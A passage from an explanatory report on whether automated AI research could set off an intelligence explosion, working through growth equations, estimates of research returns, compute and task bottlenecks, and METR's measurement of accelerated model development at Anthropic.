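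Hanson also gave a good reason to study the subject, perhaps unintentionally. In a 2012 comment on Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, he argued that conflict between generations gets worse as change speeds up, whether or not the younger generation is artificial. If so, how fast AI will improve is one of the most important things to find out. Retirement savings work because retirees can count on the same courts and currency for thirty years. It's far from obvious that they would work in an economy that doubles every two months.

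Hanson still wanted researchers to look for ways in which conflicts with AI would differ from the usual kind, and he suggested a few. Faster growth might mean that many more generations are alive at once. A copied mind might keep its predecessor's values better than a child keeps its parents', and engineers might be able to write values into a machine explicitly. His argument would hold even if an explosion were certain, but it applies to general discussions of superintelligence, not to these more specific questions.

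### Does it matter either way?

On 27 September 2026, the day before the white paper came out, the economist and blogger Noah Smith published Naam's sceptical essay with his own introduction. Naam calculates that the self-improvement loop is several times too weak to sustain itself. Smith called himself agnostic about that and said we would have to wait and see, but he was more interested in whether the answer matters in practice. He wrote that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will soon be so in most or all of them, and that the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" whether or not there is an explosion in 2027.

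Smith returned to the subject in November in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). He writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have.

Smith has support from people who take explosions very seriously. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a century of progress in a decade, but this forecast doesn't depend on a software feedback loop. It requires only AI that can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, and the progress would come even if computing power stopped growing and algorithms improved more slowly. If that is right, most of the new weapons, lost jobs and legal puzzles will arrive even without such a loop. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in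 *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about the direction in which AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Smith is in effect saying that the direction is enough to worry about.

But speed matters a great deal for some problems. The thirteen years between 2027 and 2040 would give governments time to pass laws, train inspectors and learn from the first serious accidents. According to GovAI's summary, risks could arrive faster than society can adapt to them, and people might have little or no oversight of research that AI systems carry out themselves. A small lead could also become decisive. A company six months ahead of its rival is half a year of progress ahead at today's pace, but five years ahead if it has spent those six months moving ten times as fast. A government that relied on competition to keep that company in check could then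 find that the competition was gone.

Smith's argument holds for only some research. An economist who studies how to support people after AI takes their jobs can ignore the debate about an intelligence explosion almost entirely, and will probably do more good that way. The same is true of much of the work on AI and biological weapons. But GovAI's summary also proposes a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities and a way to shut down dangerous experiments. Anyone designing these measures needs to know how quickly progress could accelerate and what the early signs would be.

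## Whether better AI outpaces the rising difficulty of research

Whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion depends on whether an AI research workforce would grow faster than the difficulty of its work. Researchers have only rough estimates of the few numbers that determine the answer.

### The growth model

Most recent work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas. Ord explains how researchers have adapted it to AI. Let A be software efficiency and L the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

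dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where k is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. A lower value means some of them try the same ideas or spend time coordinating. At 0.75, ten times as many researchers make only 5.6 times as much progress.

The exponent β (beta) represents how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that percentage halves by the time the software is four times as good.

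As long as people do the research, better software doesn't add to L, so with any β above 0 progress slows down unless companies keep hiring. That changes once AI does all the work. The amount of research labour is then the stock of chips, H, multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on them, so L = H × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k × H^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, this is the general growth equation dA/dt = kAᵖ, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if p is above 1, that is, if λ is larger than β.

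Researchers usually express the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, the research workforce has to grow about 1.6-fold with each doubling of software efficiency to keep the doublings at a steady pace. An AI workforce grows twofold, which is more than enough. If r is 0.67, the workforce would have to grow 2.8-fold, so twofold growth isn't enough.

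The letter r means different things in different papers. Ord uses it for the exponent p, while Davidson and most others use it for λ/β. The two numbers usually differ, but both cross 1 when λ equals β.

### Ten doublings

Suppose AI does all software research, the stock of chips is fixed, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long the software takes to become about a thousand times as efficient, which requires ten doublings.

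| λ | β | r = λ/β | Ord's exponent | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.84 | 31 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 months |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 148 months |

The tenth doubling takes between five and six weeks when r is 1.5 and well over two years when r is 0.67. The two cases would be indistinguishable after the first doubling, and even the second would take about five months when r is 1.5 and seven when r is 0.67.

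Even if r is 1.5, progress after ten doublings is only 5.7 times as fast as at the start. Reaching ten times the starting speed takes about three more doublings, but these happen within three months. Four months later, the equation gives infinite efficiency.

In 1985 Solomonoff described one of the oldest versions of this model, which is also the most explosive. He imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers and then work twice as fast themselves. This sets λ at 1 and β at 0, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and computer speed reaches infinity after four years. But keeping Moore's law going took more and more researchers, so β wasn't 0 even for chips.

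The value of r, the ratio of λ to β, determines whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the gap between the two exponents. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.2, r is still 1.5, but ten doublings take 45 months instead of 31. The gap is 0.25 in the top row of the table and about 0.4 in the white paper's worked example, where each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. This is a problem for forecasters, because the usual way of estimating r gives only the ratio.

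### Estimating r from past progress

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the rate at which software has improved by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this ratio equals r if software has improved at a steady percentage rate.

In Thorstad's chip figures, the eighteenfold rise in effort is a little over four doublings, and it produced about 21 doublings of capacity, so r was about 5. Chip progress still didn't become explosive, because a high r matters only if the technology being improved also does the research, and better chips did very little of it.

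Eth and Davidson concluded in March 2025 that r for AI software is probably above 1, but that the evidence is thin. They drew on 2024 estimates by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, researchers at Epoch AI, who compared how quickly several kinds of program became more efficient with how quickly the effort to improve them grew. Their estimate of r was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good records of their tests, and above 1 for most of the others, including image recognition.

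In a follow-up model later in 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. If λ is 0.75 and the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months at the top of the range, 42 months in the middle, and about a thousand years at the bottom.

If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, it has about a 58 percent chance of being above 1. That is not far from the even odds that Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives the software loop. Readers told that r is "probably above 1" may think the result is much firmer than this.

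The estimates also come from a period when companies were adding researchers and chips together, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from each. According to Cunningham and colleagues, staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, while the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If most of the progress came from the experiments that the extra chips made possible, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than these values of r imply.

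### Would AI researchers duplicate more work or less?

Past estimates of r describe human research teams, and λ could be quite different for AI. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert argues that putting more agents and computing power on a problem produces more loss and repetition, which would imply a low λ. This could determine whether progress accelerates. If β is 0.5, lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.5 reduces r from 1.5 to 1, and the acceleration disappears.

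Lambert's worry is plausible, especially for copies of a single model, which are likely to have similar ideas. But Eth and Davidson expect AI labour to involve less duplication than human labour. One reason to agree is that better software can make AI researchers faster or more capable, not only more numerous. Doubling a researcher's speed doesn't create the risk of repeated experiments that adding a second researcher does.

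Ord considers an even more favourable case, in which AI researchers benefit slightly from each other's work, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. Growth would then be super-exponential but without a singularity, though Ord thinks even a little duplication or added difficulty could easily prevent this.

There is hardly any direct evidence on λ for AI researchers. A company could get some by giving the same research problem to groups of ten, a hundred and a thousand agents and comparing how much each group achieves. Until someone publishes results like that, any value of λ that forecasters use for AI researchers is a guess, whether they carry it over from human teams or adjust it.

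### Several loops at once

So far the model has included only software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Davidson, Houlden, Basil Halperin and Korinek, models feedback between several kinds of research. Better software helps to design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Their condition for explosive growth is that these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

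Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this model, express the condition using a grid that shows, for every pair of inputs, the percentage by which a 1 percent rise in one speeds up the growth of the other. Growth accelerates if the grid's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures how strongly all the inputs reinforce each other, is above 1.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up further software improvement by 0.8 percent, and the figure for chips is 0.7 percent. Both are below 1, so neither loop could sustain acceleration by itself. If a 1 percent improvement in either one also speeds up improvement in the other by 0.3 percent, the dominant eigenvalue is 1.05 and growth accelerates. If the cross-effects are 0.2 percent, the eigenvalue is 0.96 and growth slows down.

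So someone can think r for software is below 1 and still expect an explosion. In the paper's simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. This result holds even with bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

The economic loops also operate within a single company. A better model brings in more revenue, which the company spends on chips for training, on experiments and on running more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is already happening. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though outside investors still pay for most of their spending. Part of this loop doesn't need better algorithms, because revenue can pay for larger training runs that produce better models. This loop is slower than the software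 loop because it depends on making chips and building data centres.

### Naam's calculation

Naam was much more sceptical in his September 2026 essay. He wrote that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He still expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. He also says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

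His chart of the loop's strength uses a model from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and colleagues all belong. In their own paper, they also find that the loop is currently too weak, but by a much smaller margin.

They multiply three numbers together. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips:

- the returns to research, r
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
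- how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency improves

They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, judging by how scores have risen with training compute. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double the research effort, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

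Cunningham and colleagues use companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers to estimate that, since coding agents appeared, each one-point gain in AI capability has raised research effort by about 9 percent. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about half. This gives the feedback loop a strength of 0.59, and it would have to be 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. They add that the 9 percent figure has been rising, and that their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

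The same model can also produce a shortfall as large as Naam's. The calculation can start from the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, rather than from engineers' reports. If companies spend efficiently, a 1 percent rise in AI labour raises research effort by 1 percent times that share. Older studies of how far a better model can replace a larger number of copies imply that one index point is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. No public data exist on the budget share. If it is 10 percent, each index point raises research effort by 1.5 to 3 percent, which is a tenth to a fifth of the threshold.

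### The assumption that makes the results differ

The same calculation gives a very different answer when AI does more of the research.

| Share of research spending that goes on AI researchers | Gain in research effort per index point | Compared with the 15 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5–3% | 5–10 times too weak |
| 50% | 7.5–15% | From half the required strength to about enough |
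| 100% | 15–30% | From about enough to twice the required strength |

The value of r is 1 in every row, but the share of research effort that comes from AI varies. That share is the main assumption separating the optimistic estimates from the sceptical ones. Eth and Davidson consider what happens after AI has taken over all the research, when doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce. Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop in which people and experiments still provide most of the effort, so doubling software efficiency adds much less research effort.

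These results are compatible, because a loop could be too weak today and strong enough after full automation. Halperin is an author of both the model in which a singularity arrives in six years and the one in which the present loop is too weak.

Naam, however, intends his argument to apply even to fully autonomous self-improvement. Current data can support that conclusion only if the loop gets little stronger as AI takes over more of the work, and in this model it gets much stronger. He seems to be right that the loop can't sustain itself yet, but that isn't good evidence about what would happen after full automation.

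The bottom row of the table is an upper limit, though, because even a company with no human researchers would have to spend part of its budget on chips for experiments. If it spent half on AI researchers and half on experiments, the loop would be near the threshold at best. How much experiments limit the process is a separate dispute about computing power.

### A loop below the threshold can still matter

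Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still have a large effect if it is close to the threshold. Suppose companies keep adding people and chips at a steady rate, and call the strength of the feedback loop G, where G is below 1. A 1 percent improvement in software then leads to a further improvement of G percent, which leads to another of G² percent, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − G) percent.

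If the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, as Naam calculates, G is between 0.1 and 0.2, and software progress eventually runs 11 to 25 percent faster than it would without the feedback. With Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.59, it runs about 2.4 times as fast. If G is 0.9, it runs ten times as fast, which would be an explosion by the white paper's definition even though the loop doesn't sustain itself. The explosion would last only as long as companies could keep adding people and chips, which might be several years.

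METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, fits a loop of about one half much better than one of 0.1 or 0.2. This suggests that Naam's figure is too low, though a single estimate for one company isn't conclusive.

### How wide the error bars are

Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The lower estimates cover only pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, while the higher ones cover everything that goes into a model. The next table applies their calculation to each estimate and to the white paper's figure of a doubling every 4.5 months. In every row, research effort triples each year and each index point raises research productivity by 9 percent.

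| Software improvement per year | r | Gain per index point needed | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold (all software) | 1.1 | 13% | 0.7 |
| 6.3-fold (white paper) | 1.7 | 9% | 1.0 |
| 10-fold (all software) | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

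Depending on the published estimate, the loop today is almost five times too weak to sustain itself, almost exactly at the threshold, or already strong enough. The top row is the least relevant, because the leading companies don't work with small models. The other estimates still fall on both sides of the threshold.

The 9 percent figure is no firmer, because it depends on self-reported productivity gains, which range from 1.4-fold in a METR survey to about fourfold at Anthropic. For the same rise in the index, a fourfold gain implies an effect per point about four times as large as a 1.4-fold gain does. Also, an engineer who writes code four times as fast doesn't necessarily do four times as much research.

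Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this use had a 5 percent weight in total research effort and kept growing at that rate for a year, the estimate of r would fall from 1 to about 0.7. The formula would also become less reliable, because it assumes steady growth.

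Two of the paper's authors, writing about an earlier version on METR's site (2026), described the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop. They also see several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues more broadly that the data and assumptions on both sides are shakier than most people realise.

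Even a precise estimate of r for today's software might not hold for long, because r can change as the software improves. Some parts of the process have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on the chips already uses 50 percent of their capacity, no amount of AI research can make it more than twice as efficient. Other parts have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much more. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. Progress could then come in a spurt that ends once AI has found most of the easily checked improvements.

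AI could also become much better at finding algorithms without improving as much at other work, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. It would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming, where answers are also easy to check, but the rest of the economy might grow hardly any faster. An r above 1 would then be enough for an explosion in software efficiency, but not in the broader abilities that Good and Chalmers had in mind.

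## Whether computing power, time or hard-to-automate work would stop it

In the growth model, progress depends only on AI researchers. In reality, these researchers would also need chips for their experiments, might be unable to do some of the work, and would have to wait for each new model to train. Of these three constraints, a shortage of chips is the most likely to prevent a software intelligence explosion altogether. The other two mainly limit how fast and how far an explosion could go.

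### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

AI companies use a lot of computing power for experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. If a company with a few thousand researchers suddenly added a million AI researchers but no new chips, each would have less than a hundredth of the computing power for experiments that a human researcher has now. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on.

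How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power. If a company responds by using 2 percent more computing power per researcher to keep its costs down, σ is 2. If it can't change the ratio at all, σ is 0, and adding only one input doesn't raise output, just as a haulage firm that hires more drivers without buying lorries moves no more freight.

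Economists usually model this with the formula

research output = (½H^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here H is the stock of chips and L is research labour, and the halves give them equal weight. In the table, both start at 1 and only labour grows.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
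| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what this implies once AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, a lasting explosion requires only that r, the returns to research, be above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, the shortage of chips eventually limits growth. Growth could then explode only if ideas became easier to find, so that a research team of fixed size kept getting faster by itself, and they consider this fairly implausible.

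These conditions are about growth that never stops accelerating. With σ a little below 1 there is a ceiling, but that ceiling can be hundreds of times the starting level, as the table shows.

### Four companies, two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook. Wages came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements. They priced computing power at the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using. They then measured how much the ratio of computing power to staff changed when their relative price changed.

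The result was an elasticity of 2.58. If that is right, labour can easily replace computing power, and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an explosion.

In a second version, Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the latest models. The number of these near-frontier experiments a company can run then matters, rather than the number of chips it owns. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10 for this version. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

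The same history produces both answers because computing power got cheaper while the largest models grew. If the price of a calculation halves and the largest training run becomes ten times as big, an experiment of fixed size costs half as much, but one the size of the latest model costs five times as much. Over the decade, companies used far more computing power per employee. If we price computing power by the fixed-size experiment, they were switching to an input that had become cheap, as they would if it could replace staff. If we price it by the experiment the size of the latest model, they were spending a growing share of their money on an input whose price was rising faster than wages, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

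It is hard to say which version is better. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. The second relies heavily on the assumption that research used a third as much computing power as training at every company in every year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and Whitfill and Wu admit that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The figure of 90 percent for OpenAI's experiments implies a ratio of nine to one rather than the assumed one to three. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

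The more optimistic estimate is also less reliable than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, it fell to 1.49, with a margin of error that included values well below 1. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, it fell to 0.89. They describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the decisive threshold in their own theory.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive in September 2026. One later finding counts against an elasticity of exactly 0. If extra research labour had been useless without extra experiments, AI assistance could hardly have caused most of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. This argument isn't decisive, because labour may have been the scarcer input until recently, and chips could become the scarcer one as AI labour multiplies.

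How much limited computing power would hold back AI research depends heavily on what researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test a thousandth the size of the largest model reliably predicts how a change will work in that model, researchers can run a thousand times as many useful tests on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't alter the conditions for an explosion. It raises the limit on progress once. Raising it repeatedly would require AI researchers to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests or at choosing which tests to run.

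### Ideas that only work on bigger models

Chips might also limit what a company can do with a good idea. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations to see where past efficiency gains came from. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their result, a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale accounted for a factor of 2,700, and the rest for a factor of only about 2.6.

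Much past software progress may have happened only because training runs kept growing, so it is risky to extrapolate that progress to a world with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a model in which better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to use them. In that model, automated research could produce many excellent algorithms that nobody could use until more chips arrived.

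They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Companies knew their training runs would grow, so they looked for ideas that worked well at large scale. Researchers who knew they had to work with the same chips would look for different ideas and might find them.

Of the possible limits, the evidence on chips should lower the probability of a software intelligence explosion the most. If progress requires experiments nearly as large as the frontier training runs, automating research would produce at most a burst of progress that levels off early. Further progress would then require more chips, and they would help only if companies used them to run more experiments rather than train still larger models. If small experiments are enough, the supply of chips barely affects the probability. We can't tell from the available data which is true.

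### The part of the work that stays human

Thorstad's example of a computation that can never become more than ten times faster illustrates the argument about hard-to-automate work. The best-known version of this argument is a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In their model, output requires many different tasks, and doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another, so the slow tasks limit total output. This is why the economists stressed full automation as a condition for explosive growth.

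Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI takes over 90 days' worth of the work. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, of which people need 10. In general, if AI does a share a of the work and does it s times as fast,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a/s)

| Share that AI does | AI 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
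| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

The last column gives the ceilings, which rule out infinite growth as long as people do any essential part of the work, but still allow a very large explosion. At 99 percent automation, a century of AI progress at today's pace could take a year. At 99.9 percent, a year's progress could take less than nine hours. The other columns show that the AI's speed also limits the gain. A company whose AI does 99.9 percent of the work at ten times human speed still gets less than a tenfold gain.

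Tadepalli applies the weak-link model to AI research and gets the same ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 if tasks can't replace each other at all. In this model, a company reaches those ceilings by moving all its staff to the tasks that AI can't do. That works only if ten times as many people can do the last tenth of the work ten times as fast, which they can't if that tenth is the research director's judgement about what to try next.

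But the ceilings are much higher if tasks can partly replace each other. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, the ceilings become 100, 10,000 and 1 million.

The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how quickly, assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and that research work has the same spread of task lengths as 96 of METR's test tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon would then automate about 60 percent of the work still done by people. If 90 percent of the work were already automated, two doublings would cut the human share from 10 percent to 4 percent and then to 1.6 percent, and the simple ceiling would rise from 10 to about 25 and then to about 60.

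According to METR, the time horizon doubled every 131 days between 2023 and 2025. Tadepalli attributes just under half of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, so with a fixed stock of chips, each doubling would take more than nine months.

In this model, an explosion can sustain itself even if people always do some of the work, as long as their share shrinks fast enough and the efficiency of running AI grows fast enough. Tadepalli tried 200,000 combinations of plausible values. Automation was fast enough in 85 percent of them, efficiency grew fast enough in 56 percent, and both conditions held in 49 percent. Tadepalli warns that the last figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence. Comparing the two conditions is more informative. Efficiency growth was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the combinations,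 which makes hard-to-automate work look like the smaller obstacle. Even if tasks can't replace each other at all, automation proceeds about a third faster than an explosion requires when everything else is set to Tadepalli's central values.

A sceptic might caution against relying too heavily on that margin, since the calculation assumes that length is what makes a task hard.

 

That objection has force, because choosing which of fifty ideas should get the company's chips might take a person an hour, and AI might still do it badly for years. Tadepalli's model also errs in the other direction, because it doesn't account separately for AI that chooses research directions better than any human. The model leaves out chips for experiments, so the 49 percent figure doesn't reflect what may be the most important constraint.

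Hard-to-automate work therefore lowers the probability of an explosion only moderately, unless some essential task cannot be automated for a long time. It affects speed more, because progress would level off at a pace set by the tasks humans still had to do, and would pick up again whenever AI learned to do one of them.

### Each turn of the loop takes time

The growth model assumes that software improves continuously, with each tiny gain used immediately in the search for the next. In practice, a company has to build, train and test a better system before using it. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. It can be seconds for an AI that rewrites the software around itself, months for one that improves the training of its successor, and decades for one that has to replace the machines that print today's most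 advanced chips.

Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all those turns add up to an infinite total.

Each turn of the loop adds a finite amount, so reaching an infinite result by the date in question requires infinitely many turns before then, which is possible only under the first condition. The second condition is necessary because gains that shrink quickly enough have a finite sum even if they never stop.

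In Solomonoff's 1985 example, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The example meets both conditions, but it also shows how hard the first is to meet. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half, and the twentieth would take two minutes, which is too short for anyone to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

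Even if generation times shrink towards zero, capability may never reach infinity. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a thousand generations take about seven and a half years and a million take about fourteen. The total grows without limit, so infinitely many generations would take for ever. If the times instead shrink with the square of the generation number (a year, a quarter of a year, a ninth of a year), infinitely many generations fit into less than 20 months.

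If each generation takes a fixed time, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains. It can still grow very fast. Suppose each generation takes six months and adds the square of the present capability. Starting from 10, capability goes to 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million, a fifteen-million-fold rise in 18 months.

This example shows why Ord's theorem is only mildly reassuring. The theorem makes a vertical asymptote less likely, because generation times almost certainly can't approach zero, but it still allows super-exponential growth. Ord thinks it makes super-exponential growth without an asymptote the normal form of an intelligence explosion.

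Suppose each doubling of computer speed in Solomonoff's example takes at least three months. Four years from the start, computers are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. Their speed then grows 16-fold every year, so six years from the start they are more than 8,000 times as fast, compared with eight times at the original pace.

Since hardly anyone expects infinite capability, the theorem has little bearing on how probable the explosion in GovAI's white paper is, but it does raise a question about the speed. In the worked example behind the five-week figure, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks, but a training run can take three months or more. To keep up that pace, each run would have to produce about six doublings, a 64-fold improvement. Otherwise, most of the gains would have to come from changes that don't require a new run, such as making a finished model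 run faster, and those changes may run out sooner.

### Why a million researchers can't finish in an afternoon

Companies might hope to shorten each turn by putting more AI researchers on it. In the standard model, adding researchers speeds up progress without limit. If λ, the exponent that accounts for duplicated effort, is 0.75, a workforce a million times as large makes progress about 32,000 times as fast, so a year's progress takes 17 minutes.

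*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this is implausible. Today's engineers couldn't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them joined it, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them in sequence. AI research has the same problem. Many computations in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. Researchers also have to combine their findings and avoid repeating each other's work.

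Trammell proposes that a project can productively use only a limited number of researchers at any given time, and that better tools raise this limit. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of AI labour, it has no effect. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may take longer, and if it rises too slowly, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI researchers should start with an advantage over human ones, since they can share code and experimental records instantly and new copies need no training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump for this reason, and still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. But hardly anyone has studied how quickly the limit rises, so even accurate past estimates of r can't settle the question.

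*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly gains can compound. The rising difficulty of research can then end the acceleration.

### Where growth would level off

Ord closes by describing how an explosion might unfold if there is a shortest possible generation time. Progress starts out exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, each generation takes less time and the growth rate rises, making growth super-exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Finally, it slows as capability approaches some ceiling.

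An intelligence explosion could stop far below the best possible intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Long before that point, AI might reach the limits of neural networks or silicon chips. The system that starts the explosion might also have flaws that end it early. Ord points out that people who discuss intelligence explosions often assume the result would be close to omniscient, which doesn't follow if AI reaches any of these lower limits first. Different explosions could also end at different levels of intelligence.

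Gaps in training data could make the results of an intelligence explosion uneven. People have never written down much of what they know about particular places, workplaces and crafts, and an AI can't learn it just by thinking faster. The resulting system might surpass every mathematician but still lack skills that an experienced nurse or plumber uses every day.

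## What measurements inside AI companies show so far

Most of the data behind the disputes over returns and bottlenecks come from years when people did nearly all AI research. In November 2026, figures from inside Anthropic and OpenAI gave a first look at what happens when AI does a good part of it. Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. That is still far short of fitting years of progress into months. The speedup could be the start of an explosion, or the pace could level off.

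### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

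The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The recent rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

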